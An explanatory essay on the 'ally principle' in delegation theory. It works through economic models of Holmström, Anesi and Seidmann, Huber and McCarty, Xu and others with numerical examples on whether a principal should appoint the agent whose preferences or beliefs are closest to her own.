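# The ally principle: whether to delegate decisions to the agent whose preferences are closest to one's own

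## The question and the basic model of delegation

Delegation means handing a decision to someone else while still caring about the outcome. A minister delegates when she appoints the head of a food-safety agency, who will learn things about contaminants that she has no time to learn and then set the legal limits. Suppose the two remaining candidates know the science equally well, work equally hard and would hold the same powers. One weighs public health against costs to farmers almost exactly as the minister does, while the other would set a stricter limit than she wants, whatever the evidence. The ally principle is the claim that she should appoint the first candidate. More generally, it is the claim that, other things equal, a principal (the person or body that holds the right to decide and may delegate it) does best with the agent (the person, body or system that receives the decision)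 whose preferences are closest to her own.

Most writers on delegation assume the ally principle instead of arguing for it. Gersen and Vermeule (2012), in *Delegating to Enemies*, call it an axiom of institutional design and say it underlies theories of how legislatures delegate to agencies and how higher courts delegate to lower ones. They dispute it, and gave the name "enemy principle" to cases where a principal gains by delegating to an agent who does not share her preferences. Bendor, Glazer and Hammond (2000), in *Theories of Delegation in Political Science*, had already asked under what conditions a rational principal will use the ally principle at all. Their survey, which the *Annual Review of Political Science* published in 2001, covers models in which a boss and a subordinate each pursue their own goals.

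The ally principle applies when other things are equal. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo 2010) notes that in the standard models, the principal always prefers the ideologically closest agent if the agents differ only in ideology. If the closer candidate also knows less toxicology, the minister has to weigh closeness against competence, and the ally principle does not determine which choice is better. The harder cases are those in which the difference in preferences itself changes something else, such as how thoroughly the agent investigates, because it is then impossible to vary closeness and hold the rest fixed.

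### Whether, to whom, and with how much discretion

The minister has three decisions to make, which discussions of delegation often fail to separate. She must decide whether to delegate or set the limits herself. If she delegates, she must also decide whom to appoint and how much discretion to allow, meaning the range of decisions the agent may make.

Authors use "ally principle" both for a claim about whom to appoint and for a claim about how much discretion to give an agent. Jo uses it for the choice of agent. Gersen and Vermeule write that principals delegate *more authority* to agents who share their preferences, and *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020), a theoretical paper on a principal who chooses among an agent's proposals, has much the same formulation. In public administration, Palus and Yackee (2017), in *Partisan Alignment and Delegation to the U.S.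 Bureaucracy*, likewise apply the phrase to the discretion that elected politicians give to officials.

A principal can prefer to appoint the agent closer to her without giving him more discretion. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann 2011) examines both appointment and discretion in a model where the facts can take only a limited number of values. When the agent's disagreement with the principal increases slightly, she usually offers him the same number of options, each shifted slightly upwards, so she does not give him less discretion in the usual sense. Yet she still strictly prefers to appoint the agent who disagrees with her less. In Huber and McCarty's 2004 model of agencies with low administrative capacity, as Jo summarises it, the legislature gives greater discretion to the more distant agent but would still be better off with an ally.

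The confusion also affects the evidence. Jo notes that most empirical studies test the principle indirectly, by checking whether legislatures delegate more when one party controls both the legislature and the executive. A positive result would help show whether and how freely legislatures delegate, but would reveal little about whom they would pick from a shortlist. From here on, "ally principle" means the claim about whom to appoint.

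### The model in numbers

The economist Bengt Holmström gave the delegation problem its standard mathematical form in 1977 and again in *On The Theory of Delegation*, which circulated as a Northwestern University discussion paper before its publication in 1984. In his model, a principal faces an agent who knows more than she does and wants something different. She can use his knowledge only by giving him discretion, but discretion also lets him bias the decision toward his own preferences, a dilemma described in *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023). The simplest version of the model can be worked by hand and is still used, for instance in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026).

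Start with the state, the unknown fact on which the best decision depends. In the minister's case it is how harmful a contaminant is, on a scale from 0 to 1. She regards every value on that scale as equally likely. The decision lies on the same scale: 0 leaves the contaminant unrestricted and 1 bans it. She wants the decision to match the state exactly, and if it misses she suffers a quadratic loss, the square of the distance between them:

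principal's loss = (decision − state)²

Squaring makes large mistakes disproportionately bad, so a miss of 0.2 costs four times as much as a miss of 0.1. The agent observes the state and has a loss of the same shape, except that he wants a decision higher than hers by a fixed amount b, his bias:

agent's loss = (decision − state − b)²

If the contaminant's harm is 0.5 and the agent's bias is 0.1, the principal wants a restriction of 0.5 and the agent wants 0.6. The gap between them equals the agent's bias, b, in every state, so the closest agent is the one whose b is smallest in absolute value. An agent who wants laxer limits has a negative b. The principal cannot use payments to reward the agent for one decision over another, and the agent cannot turn the job down. *Random Cap* (2026), a paper on delegation when the principal is unsure how the states are distributed, keeps both assumptions.

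Suppose first that the minister decides alone. With no information beyond the range, her best choice is the midpoint, 1/2. Sometimes that is exactly right and sometimes it misses by as much as 1/2. The average squared miss is the variance of a uniform distribution on the unit interval:

∫₀¹ (1/2 − θ)² dθ = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

where θ stands for the state.

If she gives the agent full discretion, he sees the state and chooses the state plus b. His decision misses her ideal by b every time, so her loss is b². She should therefore delegate when b² is less than 1/12, her expected loss from deciding without knowing the state. This holds when b is below about 0.29. With a bias of 0.1, her loss is 0.010, roughly an eighth of her loss from deciding uninformed. With a bias of 0.3, her loss is 0.090, and she would do slightly better deciding herself.

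The threshold depends on how uncertain the principal is, so an agent's bias is large or small only relative to that uncertainty. If the range of possible states were twice as wide, her expected loss from guessing would be four times as large, and she would tolerate twice the bias.

By the same calculation, her expected loss is 0.010 if she delegates to an informed agent with a bias of 0.1 and 0.040 if his bias is 0.2, so the closer agent is better, as the ally principle predicts. But if the closer candidate had a bias of only 0.05 and no knowledge of the state, he would choose 0.55, his best guess, and her expected loss would be 0.086. That is worse than deciding alone, and more than double her loss from delegating to the informed candidate whose bias is four times as large.

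So far the agent has either chosen freely or had no role. The principal can also offer a delegation set, a list of permitted decisions that she fixes before the agent chooses. Anesi and Seidmann give the example of a judge who tells a jury which verdicts it may return after weighing the evidence. In the minister's case, the list might include every limit up to some maximum strictness.

In Holmström's model, that maximum is 1 − b, where b is the agent's bias, as Melumad and Shibano proved in 1991. An agent with a bias of 0.2 therefore has a cap of 0.8. When the state is below 0.6, he gets the decision he wants. Above 0.6, he wants to exceed the cap but has to stop at 0.8. The states between 0.6 and 1 average 0.8, so the minister would also choose 0.8 herself if she knew only that the harm was in that range. The cap reduces her expected loss from 0.040 to 0.029. For any bias up to one half,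 her expected loss with this cap is b² − (4/3)b³.

A cap lets the principal benefit from some agents she should otherwise refuse. If the agent has full discretion, she should refuse him when his bias exceeds 0.29. If she sets the best cap, she gains from delegating whenever his bias is below 0.5. At a bias of 0.5, the best cap is 0.5, which is the decision she would make without him. For example, an agent with a bias of 0.3 is worse than no agent if he has full discretion, but better than no agent if his decisions are capped at 0.7.

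### Commitment, and what happens without it

All of these figures assume that the principal commits to a rule in advance and does not overturn the resulting decision. That is a strong assumption, because she will often want to overturn it. When an agent with a bias of 0.1 sets the limit at 0.6, the minister can work out that the harm must be 0.5, and she would then like to change the limit to 0.5. An agent who expects this will start asking for more than he wants. She will discount his requests further, and his choice will stop revealing the state. Economists call this a commitment problem, meaning that the principal cannot bind herself now to do something she will not want to do later. A statute can ease the problem by giving the agency head a fixed term and the final say over limits.

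A principal who keeps the power to overturn the agent's decisions is, in effect, only getting advice. Theorists call this cheap talk, because the adviser loses nothing by giving it and it binds nobody. Anesi and Seidmann point out that choosing a delegation set is the same as playing the cheap-talk game, except that the listener moves first and commits to a response to every possible message.

Under the formulas that Jain and Roy set out for the uniform case, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 can credibly convey only whether the state is below or above 0.3. The minister chooses 0.15 if he reports "below" and 0.65 if he reports "above". The dividing line is 0.3 because an adviser who sees exactly that state wants 0.4, halfway between the two decisions. He therefore has no reason to misreport on either side of the line. The minister's expected loss is 0.031, about three times what it would be if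 she let him decide. Once the bias reaches 0.25, he can credibly convey nothing, and she has to guess.

The table gives the principal's expected loss under each arrangement, assuming that the two sides communicate as informatively as they can. If the principal decides alone, the expected loss is 0.083.

| Agent's bias | Full discretion | Discretion up to the best cap | Advice only |
|---|---|---|---|
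| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.061 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

A principal does better to give the agent full discretion than to ask for advice whenever the agent could credibly convey any information. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) established more generally that a principal would rather hand over control than ask for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

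In every column, the minister's loss never falls as the agent's bias grows, so in this model she can do no better than the closest agent under any of the three arrangements. The general proof requires conditions that the example was built to meet. A minister who can cap the choices of an agent with a bias of 0.3 has a smaller loss (0.054) than one who can only listen to an agent with a bias of 0.2 (0.061), so the terms of the appointment can matter more than the choice between two candidates.

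Holmström's agent differs from the principal only in what he wants, and he knows the state from the outset. Actual agents may also differ from her in their prior beliefs, the probabilities a person gives to each state before investigating. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko, Senkov and colleagues, 2022) studies a principal and an agent who share the same aims but have different prior beliefs. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent begins as ignorant as the principal and can learn the state only through effort that he dislikes and she cannot observe. They note that the principal wants an agent who already knows the state to have as little bias as possible. When the agent has to work to learn the state, they find conditions under which she does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one.

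## The case for choosing the closest agent

The most general argument for the ally principle does not depend on any particular model. Suppose an agent shares the principal's beliefs and her whole objective, including how she would weigh his hours of work against a better decision. Whatever he learns, he ranks the available actions as she would if she knew the same things. He investigates for as long as she would want him to and then makes the decision she would make. By her standards, no one else with the same abilities, information and powers could do better.

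If a principal gains by choosing someone other than the ally, some further difference or limit must be involved. The ally may know less. He may also want the same contaminant limits as the minister but value his free time more than she does, so that he stops reading toxicology studies too early. He then has no bias over the limits but does not share her whole objective. If farmers' groups behave differently depending on who runs the agency, the appointment also changes the situation the agent will face, while the argument only compares actions within a given situation. Anesi and Seidmann cite earlier models in which a principal picks a more biased agent either to motivate him to become informed or because other players will respond to him.

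The argument shows only that a perfect ally is best, and ministers seldom have one on the shortlist. To show that the closer of two imperfect candidates is better, one has to specify how disagreement affects decisions.

### From the perfect ally to the closer one

Suppose two agents both know the state and both want higher decisions than the principal does, one by more than the other. If they choose different decisions from the same permitted list, the less biased agent chooses the lower one. He prefers it despite his own upward bias, so the principal, who has no such bias, must prefer it too. His choice is therefore at least as good for her in every state. She can appoint him with the list she would have given the other agent and be no worse off, and she may do better still by rewriting the list.

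Anesi and Seidmann use this argument in a model with a finite number of states, but it works for any number of states and any probabilities. It requires both agents to be biased in the same direction. Suppose the list contains only 0.4 and 0.6, and the state is 0.52, so the minister prefers 0.6. An agent with a bias of 0.1 wants 0.62 and chooses 0.6. An agent with a bias of −0.05 wants 0.47 and chooses 0.4. The second agent's preferences are closer to hers, but in this state his choice is worse for her. Under full discretion, the closer agent's choice is better even if the two are biased in opposite directions, because each agent's choice differs from her ideal by exactly his bias.

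A short calculation shows where the best cap in Holmström's model comes from and how much bias costs the principal under it. Let c be the cap and θ the state, and take a bias b between 0 and 1/2. The agent takes the decision he wants, θ + b, as long as the state is below c − b. In higher states he chooses c. The principal's expected loss is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with the integral running from c − b to 1

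= b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

As the cap c rises, this loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². The rate is negative when c is below 1 − b and positive when c is above it, so the best cap is 1 − b.

With that cap, the agent is free in a fraction 1 − 2b of the states, and each costs the principal b². The remaining states form an interval of width 2b, and the cap sits at its midpoint. Her average loss there is the variance of a uniform distribution of that width, (2b)²/12, or b²/3. Her total expected loss is

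(1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − (4/3)b³

The slope of this expression is 2b(1 − 2b), which is positive for every bias between 0 and 1/2, so the closer agent is better throughout that range. *The Theory Of Optimal Delegation With An Application To Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2011) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a continuous range of permitted decisions to be the best rule in a more general model. It applies these results to trade agreements that set a maximum tariff and let each government choose any tariff below it.

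Bias also reduces the agent's discretion in Holmström's model, an effect that Anesi and Seidmann distinguish from the rise in the principal's loss. Under the best cap, the decisions of an agent with bias b range from b to 1 − b. The width of that range is 0.8 for a bias of 0.1 and 0.6 for a bias of 0.2, and the range shrinks to a single point at a bias of 0.5.

Under the same formula, a bias of 0.01 reduces the principal's payoff by about 0.0001, roughly a thousandth of what she loses by deciding uninformed. A perfect ally therefore has only a tiny advantage over a near ally, and a modest advantage of another kind can outweigh it. This is how Ball and Gao can find a benefit from slight bias when the agent must use his own resources to get information.

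### Which assumptions matter

In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) relaxed the standard assumptions to see which ones the literature's results depended on. According to Jo's summary, they found that the ally principle holds when the agents are fully informed and differ only in their preferred outcome, but can fail when they are imperfectly informed or differ in capacity. Bendor and Meirowitz also found that surprisingly few results about delegation depend on risk aversion, and that a surprising number depend on the assumption that uncertainty is the same whichever policy the agent chooses.

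Risk aversion matters little here because a minister who gives full discretion to an informed agent faces no gamble. Each candidate misses her preferred decision by his own bias every time, so any payoff that falls with distance ranks the candidates in the same order. This holds even for a risk-averse minister, such as one with a quadratic loss, who prefers a certain miss of 0.1 to an even chance of missing by 0.2 or not at all.

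The assumption about uncertainty matters more. In the standard model, an agent who knows the state can produce whatever outcome he wants. But if a new kind of regulation has less predictable effects than a familiar one, two people who want the same outcome could disagree about whether the new one is worth the risk. The distance between their preferred outcomes would then no longer fully measure their disagreement.

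The ally principle can hold even when candidates have imperfect information. If losses are quadratic, the appointed agent has full discretion, and all candidates have the same incomplete information, then the errors caused by missing information add the same amount to the principal's loss whomever she appoints. She therefore does best with the candidate whose bias is smallest.

Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, proves a related result for choices between two actions. One of Xu's examples is the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm gives each report of maltreatment a risk score. The service automatically accepts reports whose scores exceed certain thresholds, and a social worker decides on the others. In Xu's model the principal and the agent both see the algorithm's prediction, but only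 the agent has additional evidence. Each favours action once the probability of harm passes their own threshold. The "disagreement interval" is the range of beliefs between the two thresholds, where one would act and the other would not. Xu calls one agent more misaligned than another if his disagreement interval contains the other's.

If the agent's evidence stays the same, greater misalignment never helps the principal and sometimes hurts her. Suppose an agency wants an investigation whenever the probability of harm exceeds 0.3. One social worker investigates above 0.4, and another only above 0.6. If their evidence moves the probability to either 0.1 or 0.5, the first worker decides as the agency would, but the second wrongly leaves the 0.5 cases uninvestigated. If the evidence moves it to either 0.1 or 0.8, both workers decide as the agency would, so the second worker's greater misalignment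 does no harm.

Xu's definition does not rank every pair of candidates. A worker who investigates too rarely and one who investigates too often have disagreement intervals on opposite sides of the agency's threshold, so neither contains the other. The theorem therefore does not determine which worker the agency should choose, and the argument about lists has the same limit for agents who lean in opposite directions.

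### More discretion for a less welcome agent

A principal may give more discretion to an agent whose preferences are far from hers than she would give to a closer one, and still prefer to have the closer agent. Huber and McCarty (2004), in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, study governments whose officials often fail to produce the results they intend. They find that low capacity weakens officials' incentives to comply with legislation, so standard principles of delegation no longer hold. Their companion chapter, *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, sets out the mechanism in a model of the US Congress.

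In that model, the legislature passes a law that permits a range of results. An official chooses an action, but the result can differ from what he intended by a random error of up to Ω in either direction. If the result falls outside the permitted range, the legislature catches and punishes him with some probability. The punishment depends on the result because the legislature cannot observe what he was trying to do. An official who aims closer to what the law requires lowers his risk of punishment but gives up some of what he wants. When his errors are large, a small change of aim barely alters that risk, so the threat of punishment has less influence on him.

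As long as the expected penalty is small relative to the errors, the furthest a law can move an official from his own preferred action is

r = p / (2sΩ)

where p is the expected penalty for a violation and s is the probability that his action determines the final policy. (Otherwise the president or the legislature gets its preferred outcome by other means.) With p = 0.02, s = 0.5 and Ω = 0.2, the law can move him by at most 0.1. If his errors were only as large as 0.15, it could move him by 0.13.

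Suppose the legislature wants an outcome of 0. If the official wants 0.3, the legislature's best law sets a ceiling of 0.2, and he aims at 0.2. If the official wants 0.5, the same ceiling has no effect. Aiming at 0.5 would always break the law, because even his largest downward error would leave the result at 0.3. But he would give up too much by complying, so he aims at 0.5 and risks punishment. The legislature can influence him only by raising the ceiling, and a ceiling of 0.4 gets him to aim at 0.4.

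The more distant official therefore has the wider range of legal choices, but the legislature is worse off with him. When the official's action settles the policy, the legislature's expected squared loss is 0.167 with the more distant official and 0.047 with the closer one.

An agent's value to the principal may also not match the discretion she gives him, even when every agent obeys the rules perfectly. In Anesi and Seidmann's model, suppose the state is equally likely to be 0, 0.5 or 1. The principal can permit exactly those three decisions. An agent with a bias of 0.2 would like to add 0.2 to each, but the next option up is too far away, so he makes the decision she wants in every state. Any bias up to 0.25 does her no harm here. The ally principle therefore holds only in a weak sense, since she is indifferent between candidates with biases of 0.1 and 0.2.

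Above 0.25, disagreement becomes costly. Anesi and Seidmann's formulas give these results:

| Agent's bias | Best list of permitted decisions | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.03, 0.57, 1.03 | 0.002 |
| 0.4 | 0.1, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.020 |

The agent with a bias of 0.4 has as many options as the agent with a bias of 0.3, and his decisions vary slightly more. He has at least as much discretion by either measure, but the principal's loss is nine times as large with him.

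The principal leaves gaps in the list deliberately. In state 0, the agent with a bias of 0.4 wants a decision of 0.4, which is halfway between the permitted decisions of 0.1 and 0.7. Anesi and Seidmann assume that he takes the lower option when indifferent, so he chooses 0.1. If the principal also permitted 0.4, the agent would choose it.

The highest option, 1.1, is more than the principal ever wants. But if she lowered it to 1, the agent would choose it in the middle state too, instead of 0.7. Anesi and Seidmann suggest that academic tenure may work similarly, with a university making a dean offer overly generous terms to good candidates so that the dean is willing to dismiss bad ones.

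### When the closer candidate knows less

A principal often has to choose between an expert who disagrees with her and an ally who knows less. Suppose the state can again lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An informed agent with a bias of 0.1 and full discretion gives the principal an expected loss of 0.01. A perfect ally learns the state with probability q and otherwise shares her ignorance. When he learns it, her loss is zero. When he does not, he chooses 1/2 and her expected loss is 1/12, so overall it is

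(1 − q)/12

The ally is the better choice only if his expected loss is below the biased expert's 0.01, which requires q, the probability that he learns the state, to exceed 0.88. Even an ally who learns the state four times out of five has an expected loss of 0.017, so the principal should prefer the biased expert.

The required probability falls quickly as the expert's bias grows. It also depends on whether the principal can cap the expert's decisions:

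| Expert's bias | Ally is better if q exceeds (expert has full discretion) | Ally is better if q exceeds (expert has the best cap) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | any value | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | any value | 0.10 |

A cap on decisions makes the expert a better choice because it limits the harm from his bias, but it doesn't reduce the ally's mistakes, which come from ignorance. The more precisely a principal can restrict decisions, the less competence she should give up to get an agent whose preferences are closer to hers.

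If the closer candidate has a bias, b, and both candidates have full discretion, the principal's expected loss from appointing him is b² + (1 − q)/12. The losses from bias and ignorance add together, so the principal prefers whichever of two equally biased agents is more likely to know the state. Anesi and Seidmann report that Bendor and Meirowitz model amateurs as people who either observe the state or learn nothing, and conclude that a principal would appoint an amateur only if the amateur was less biased than the expert.

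Anesi and Seidmann show that the conclusion changes if the amateur instead cannot tell certain states apart but recognises the others. Suppose there are four equally likely states, 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and both candidates have a bias of 0.4. The best list for the expert is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.87, which gives the principal an expected loss of 0.042. If she appoints an amateur who cannot distinguish 0 from 1/3, the best list is 0.23 and 0.9, and her expected loss falls to 0.032.

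The principal can remove a tempting middle option when she delegates to the amateur, because he knows less. If the expert could choose only 0.23 or 0.9, he would take 0.9 when the state was 1/3, since he would want 0.73. To prevent that large error, the principal has to offer him an option in between and accept decisions that are still too high. The amateur knows only that the state is 0 or 1/3. On average he wants 0.57, halfway between the two permitted decisions, and he is willing to take the lower one.

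By the same calculation, an amateur with a bias of 0.45 would give the principal a loss of 0.041, still slightly below the expert's, even though the amateur knows less and disagrees with her more. This is compatible with the ally principle, which compares agents who are otherwise equal, but it is hard to reconcile with treating loyalty and expertise as virtues to be traded off. Anesi and Seidmann note that finding political appointees to be less expert does not by itself show that politicians gave up competence to get loyalty.

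Ignorance helps in this example only because it restrains a biased agent. A perfect ally who knows more can always do at least as well by the principal's standards. Anesi and Seidmann prove that no amateur beats an expert whose bias is small enough for the principal to get her ideal decision in every state, which in the four-state example means a bias of up to 1/6. They also prove that an amateur can do better over a range of larger biases, as long as the principal still gains from delegating. They add that Ivanov established a similar result for Holmström's original model in 2010.

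Xu finds another way knowledge can make a misaligned agent worse. Suppose the agency wants to investigate when the probability of harm exceeds 0.3, and the social worker when it exceeds 0.6. The algorithm puts the probability at 0.7, so both want an investigation. If the worker's own evidence is weak and can only move the probability to 0.65 or 0.75, he investigates either way. Somewhat better evidence might move it to 0.5 or 0.9. At 0.5 he stops investigating, although the agency would want him to continue. Still better evidence, which moved the probability to 0.1 or 0.9, would make him useful, because at 0.1 the agency would also want to stop. An agency that must leave every case to the worker can therefore lose when he becomes moderately better informed. In Xu's two-action model, an agency that can decide for itself after seeing the prediction never loses from the worker being better informed.

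### A principal who cares about the people affected

Closeness is harder to define when a principal cares about other people's welfare. King (2026), in *Motivation and information in foreign aid*, distinguishes two kinds of benevolent donor. To judge the results of aid, a paternalistic donor uses her own view of what is good for the recipients, while a responsive donor uses the recipients' preferences.

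Suppose the citizens of a country want a programme set at 0.5, its leader wants 0.4 and a paternalistic donor wants 0.8. If everyone is fully informed, the donor keeps control and chooses 0.8, although the leader's choice would be much better for the citizens. A responsive donor would choose 0.5 herself, and if she had to delegate, the leader would be a close ally. King also finds that when donors and leaders differ in how effectively they can carry out a programme, a paternalistic donor may delegate more or less than is best for the citizens.

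The agent may also be the person the decision affects. Simpkins (2022), in *Essays on Delegation and Voter Preferences*, compares people who delegate because someone else knows more about an option's quality with people who delegate out of concern for the other person. Those seeking expertise behave as the ally principle suggests. A decision-maker who wants a policy only when its quality is high is more willing to delegate to an expert who is likely to want it under the same condition. An altruistic decision-maker is more willing to delegate to someone she thinks disagrees with her.

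A couple deciding whether to go on a holiday illustrates the second case. She knows how much she would gain or lose by going, but not how he feels. She gives his gain half the weight of her own, and he would decide by his own gain alone. If she thinks his gain is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, Simpkins's formulas imply that she should let him decide when her own gain is between −0.25 and 0.25. If he is generally keener on the holiday, and his gain could be anything from −0.5 to 1.5, she should let him decide when her gain is between −0.375 and 0.125.

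If she is mildly opposed, with a gain of −0.3, she delegates to the keener partner but would keep the decision if she were paired with the less keen one. If she is mildly in favour, with a gain of 0.2, she keeps the decision when paired with the keener partner and delegates to the less keen one. She can choose for both of them with little risk of making him unhappy when they probably agree, but she lets him choose when he may strongly want the opposite, because she cares about his wishes and could otherwise override them.

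Simpkins's result is about whether to delegate to a particular person. It does not show that the delegator would pick the most opposed person from a shortlist. Her partner is useful because he knows his own feelings, which are part of her objective, but he gives no weight to hers. If her gain is −0.3 and his is 0.4, he will choose to go, although she puts the total at −0.1 and thinks they should stay at home. A friend who knew how her partner felt and weighed the couple's interests as she does would make the decision she wanted.

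## The case for an agent who starts out less certain than the principal

Two people who want the same outcome can still disagree about what is probably true. Suppose the minister's agency must either ban a food additive or allow it. Everyone involved wants to ban it if it is harmful and allow it if it is safe, and minds the two mistakes equally. At first, the minister puts the probability that it is harmful at 0.7. Of three candidates to run the agency, one agrees with her, another puts the probability at 0.6, and the third puts it at 0.5. Whoever gets the job will investigate, using only his own time and effort, and then decide.

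*Optimally Biased Expertise* concludes that the minister should appoint a candidate who leans the same way she does but is less sure, rather than the one who agrees with her. The like-minded candidate has no bias, and he falls short of a perfect ally only because he takes the effort of investigating into account and she does not.

That conclusion has stayed the same through the paper's revisions since 2022. Senkov's doctoral dissertation, *Essays in Strategic Information Provision* (2023), includes a version that adds tests with other ways of pricing information. The abstract of the July 2025 revision leads with confirmatory learning, in which an agent investigates in a way that favours the decision he already thought best.

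### Learning everything or nothing

The simplest case is one in which the agent can either pay a cost c and learn the truth, or learn nothing. Let m be his prior probability of harm. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If he investigates, he is sure to be right and his payoff is 1 − c. Otherwise he picks the decision that looks better and expects to be right with probability m or 1 − m, whichever is larger. His gain from investigating is therefore

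1 − c − max(m, 1 − m)

This is largest when m is 1/2, and it shrinks as he becomes more confident in either direction.

If investigating has a cost of 0.35, the like-minded candidate would get 0.65 by investigating and 0.7 by guessing. He therefore bans the additive without investigating, and the minister expects him to be right 70% of the time. The candidate whose prior is 0.6 would get 0.65 by investigating and only 0.6 by guessing, so he investigates, learns the truth and always decides correctly. The minister would have liked the like-minded candidate to investigate too, because that would have raised her chance of a correct decision from 0.7 to 1, and he would have borne the cost.

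The undecided candidate is more willing still. At a cost of 0.45 he would investigate and the candidate at 0.6 would not. His doubt does the minister no harm, since two people who know the truth make the same decision whatever they believed before. Senkov notes that when learning is all or nothing, the most uncertain agent is always at least as good a choice as any other. (This assumes that if he learns nothing, he breaks the tie the way she would.)

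### Choosing what to investigate

An agency head can seldom be certain, but he has some choice about which mistakes to guard against. He could commission studies that rarely miss a harmful additive but often raise false alarms about safe ones, or studies that rarely raise false alarms but often miss harmful additives. In the full model, he can choose any combination of the two error rates, at a cost that rises with the amount of uncertainty he expects to remove.

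The measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a belief that gives probability m to harm, it is

H(m) = −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m)

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain. It is 0.33 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.61 at 0.7, and it peaks at 0.69 when the probability is 0.5. An investigation lowers the agent's payoff by λ times the reduction in entropy he expects from it, so λ is the loss per unit of information. The loss is zero if the investigation cannot change his beliefs and large if it would leave him nearly certain.

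Let k stand for exp(1/λ), which is larger when information is easier to acquire. The agent's best plan is to investigate until his confidence in one of the two answers reaches k/(k + 1), which is 80% when k is 4. An agent who already has that much confidence does not investigate.

Every agent who investigates stops when his belief reaches 0.8 or 0.2, wherever he started. The like-minded agent starts at 0.7, so he needs only a little evidence of harm to reach 0.8 but much more evidence of safety to fall to 0.2. Because his expected belief after investigating must equal his belief before it, he has a 5/6 chance of ending at 0.8 and a 1/6 chance of ending at 0.2 (5/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.7).

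Those figures determine his error rates. He bans in five cases out of six and is right in 80% of them, so two thirds of all cases are harmful additives that he bans. He believes that 70% of all cases are harmful additives, which means he catches 95% of them. By the same arithmetic, he allows only 44% of the safe ones.

This is confirmatory learning, and it is rational. He thinks 70% of additives are harmful, so extra accuracy about harmful additives matters to him 70% of the time, and extra accuracy about safe ones matters 30% of the time. Since accuracy takes effort, he chooses to judge harmful additives more accurately than safe ones. As a result, he bans 83% of additives, although he thinks only 70% should be banned.

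The general formulas, with m again as the agent's prior, are

chance he bans a harmful additive = k/(k² − 1) × [k − (1 − m)/m]

chance he allows a safe additive = k/(k² − 1) × [k − m/(1 − m)]

They apply as long as the agent investigates, which with k equal to 4 means its prior is between 0.2 and 0.8. The last column of the table weights the two chances by the minister's own prior, 0.7 for harm and 0.3 for safety.

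| Agent's prior | Bans it if harmful | Allows it if safe | Minister's chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The undecided agent investigates most but spreads his attention evenly, which doesn't suit a minister who thinks harm is more than twice as likely as safety. She would be right more often if she banned the additive without any investigation than if she delegated to the agent who puts the chance of harm at 0.3. He removes as much uncertainty as the like-minded agent, but he concentrates on confirming that the additive is safe.

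### The best agent's prior

The best choice lies somewhere between the minister's own belief and complete doubt. To find it, let p be her prior and let x be the agent's odds of harm, m/(1 − m). Her chance of a correct decision is p times his accuracy about harmful additives plus 1 − p times his accuracy about safe ones. Substituting the two formulas gives

k/(k² − 1) × [k − p/x − (1 − p)x]

She wants p/x + (1 − p)x to be as small as possible. The first term is large when the agent doubts too much that the additive is harmful, and the second is large when he is too sure of it. As x rises, the sum changes at the rate −p/x² + (1 − p), which is zero when

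x² = p/(1 − p)

The best agent's odds are therefore the square root of the minister's odds. In terms of probabilities, his prior is

m* = √p / (√p + √(1 − p))

For p = 0.7, the square roots are 0.837 and 0.548, so the best prior is 0.837/1.385, or about 0.60.

With k equal to 4, the factor k/(k² − 1) is 4/15. The like-minded agent has odds of 0.7/0.3, so p/x is 0.3 and (1 − p)x is 0.7, which sum to 1. The minister's chance of a correct decision is therefore 4/15 × (4 − 1) = 0.80. For the undecided agent, x is 1 and the two terms are 0.7 and 0.3, so the sum is again 1 and the chance is again 0.80. The best agent has odds of 1.53, which makes each term 0.458 and their sum 0.917. The minister's chance with this agent is 4/15 × (4 − 0.917), or about 0.82.

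The like-minded and undecided agents do equally well at any value of p, provided both investigate, and any agent whose prior lies between theirs does better. The minister does not have to find the exact optimum, because any candidate with a prior between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than one who agrees with her.

A small difference in beliefs always helps the principal because a like-minded agent stops investigating sooner than she would like. He stops when a little more accuracy is no longer worth the effort to him, but she would like him to continue because she bears none of that effort. An agent with a prior of 0.69 investigates slightly more, which raises her chance of a correct decision from 0.800 to 0.805. His attention is also slightly misdirected from her point of view, but when the difference in beliefs is small, this harm is much smaller than the gain, just as a bias of 0.01 did the principal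 almost no harm in Holmström's model.

The gain is modest in this example. If the minister decides alone, she expects to be right 70% of the time. The like-minded agent raises that to 80%, and an agent with the ideal degree of doubt raises it to 82%. She would lose far more by appointing someone surer than herself, because a candidate who starts at 0.8 never investigates and leaves her at 70%.

Senkov shows that the gap between the principal's prior and the best agent's prior is widest when the principal has a fairly strong opinion. The gap is zero at p = 0.5, where an undecided minister wants an undecided agent. It peaks when p is about 0.89 and shrinks toward zero as she approaches certainty. At p = 0.9, the best agent's prior is 0.75. With k still equal to 4, the like-minded agent is too confident to investigate, while the best agent investigates a little, which raises the minister's chance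 of a correct decision from 0.900 to 0.907.

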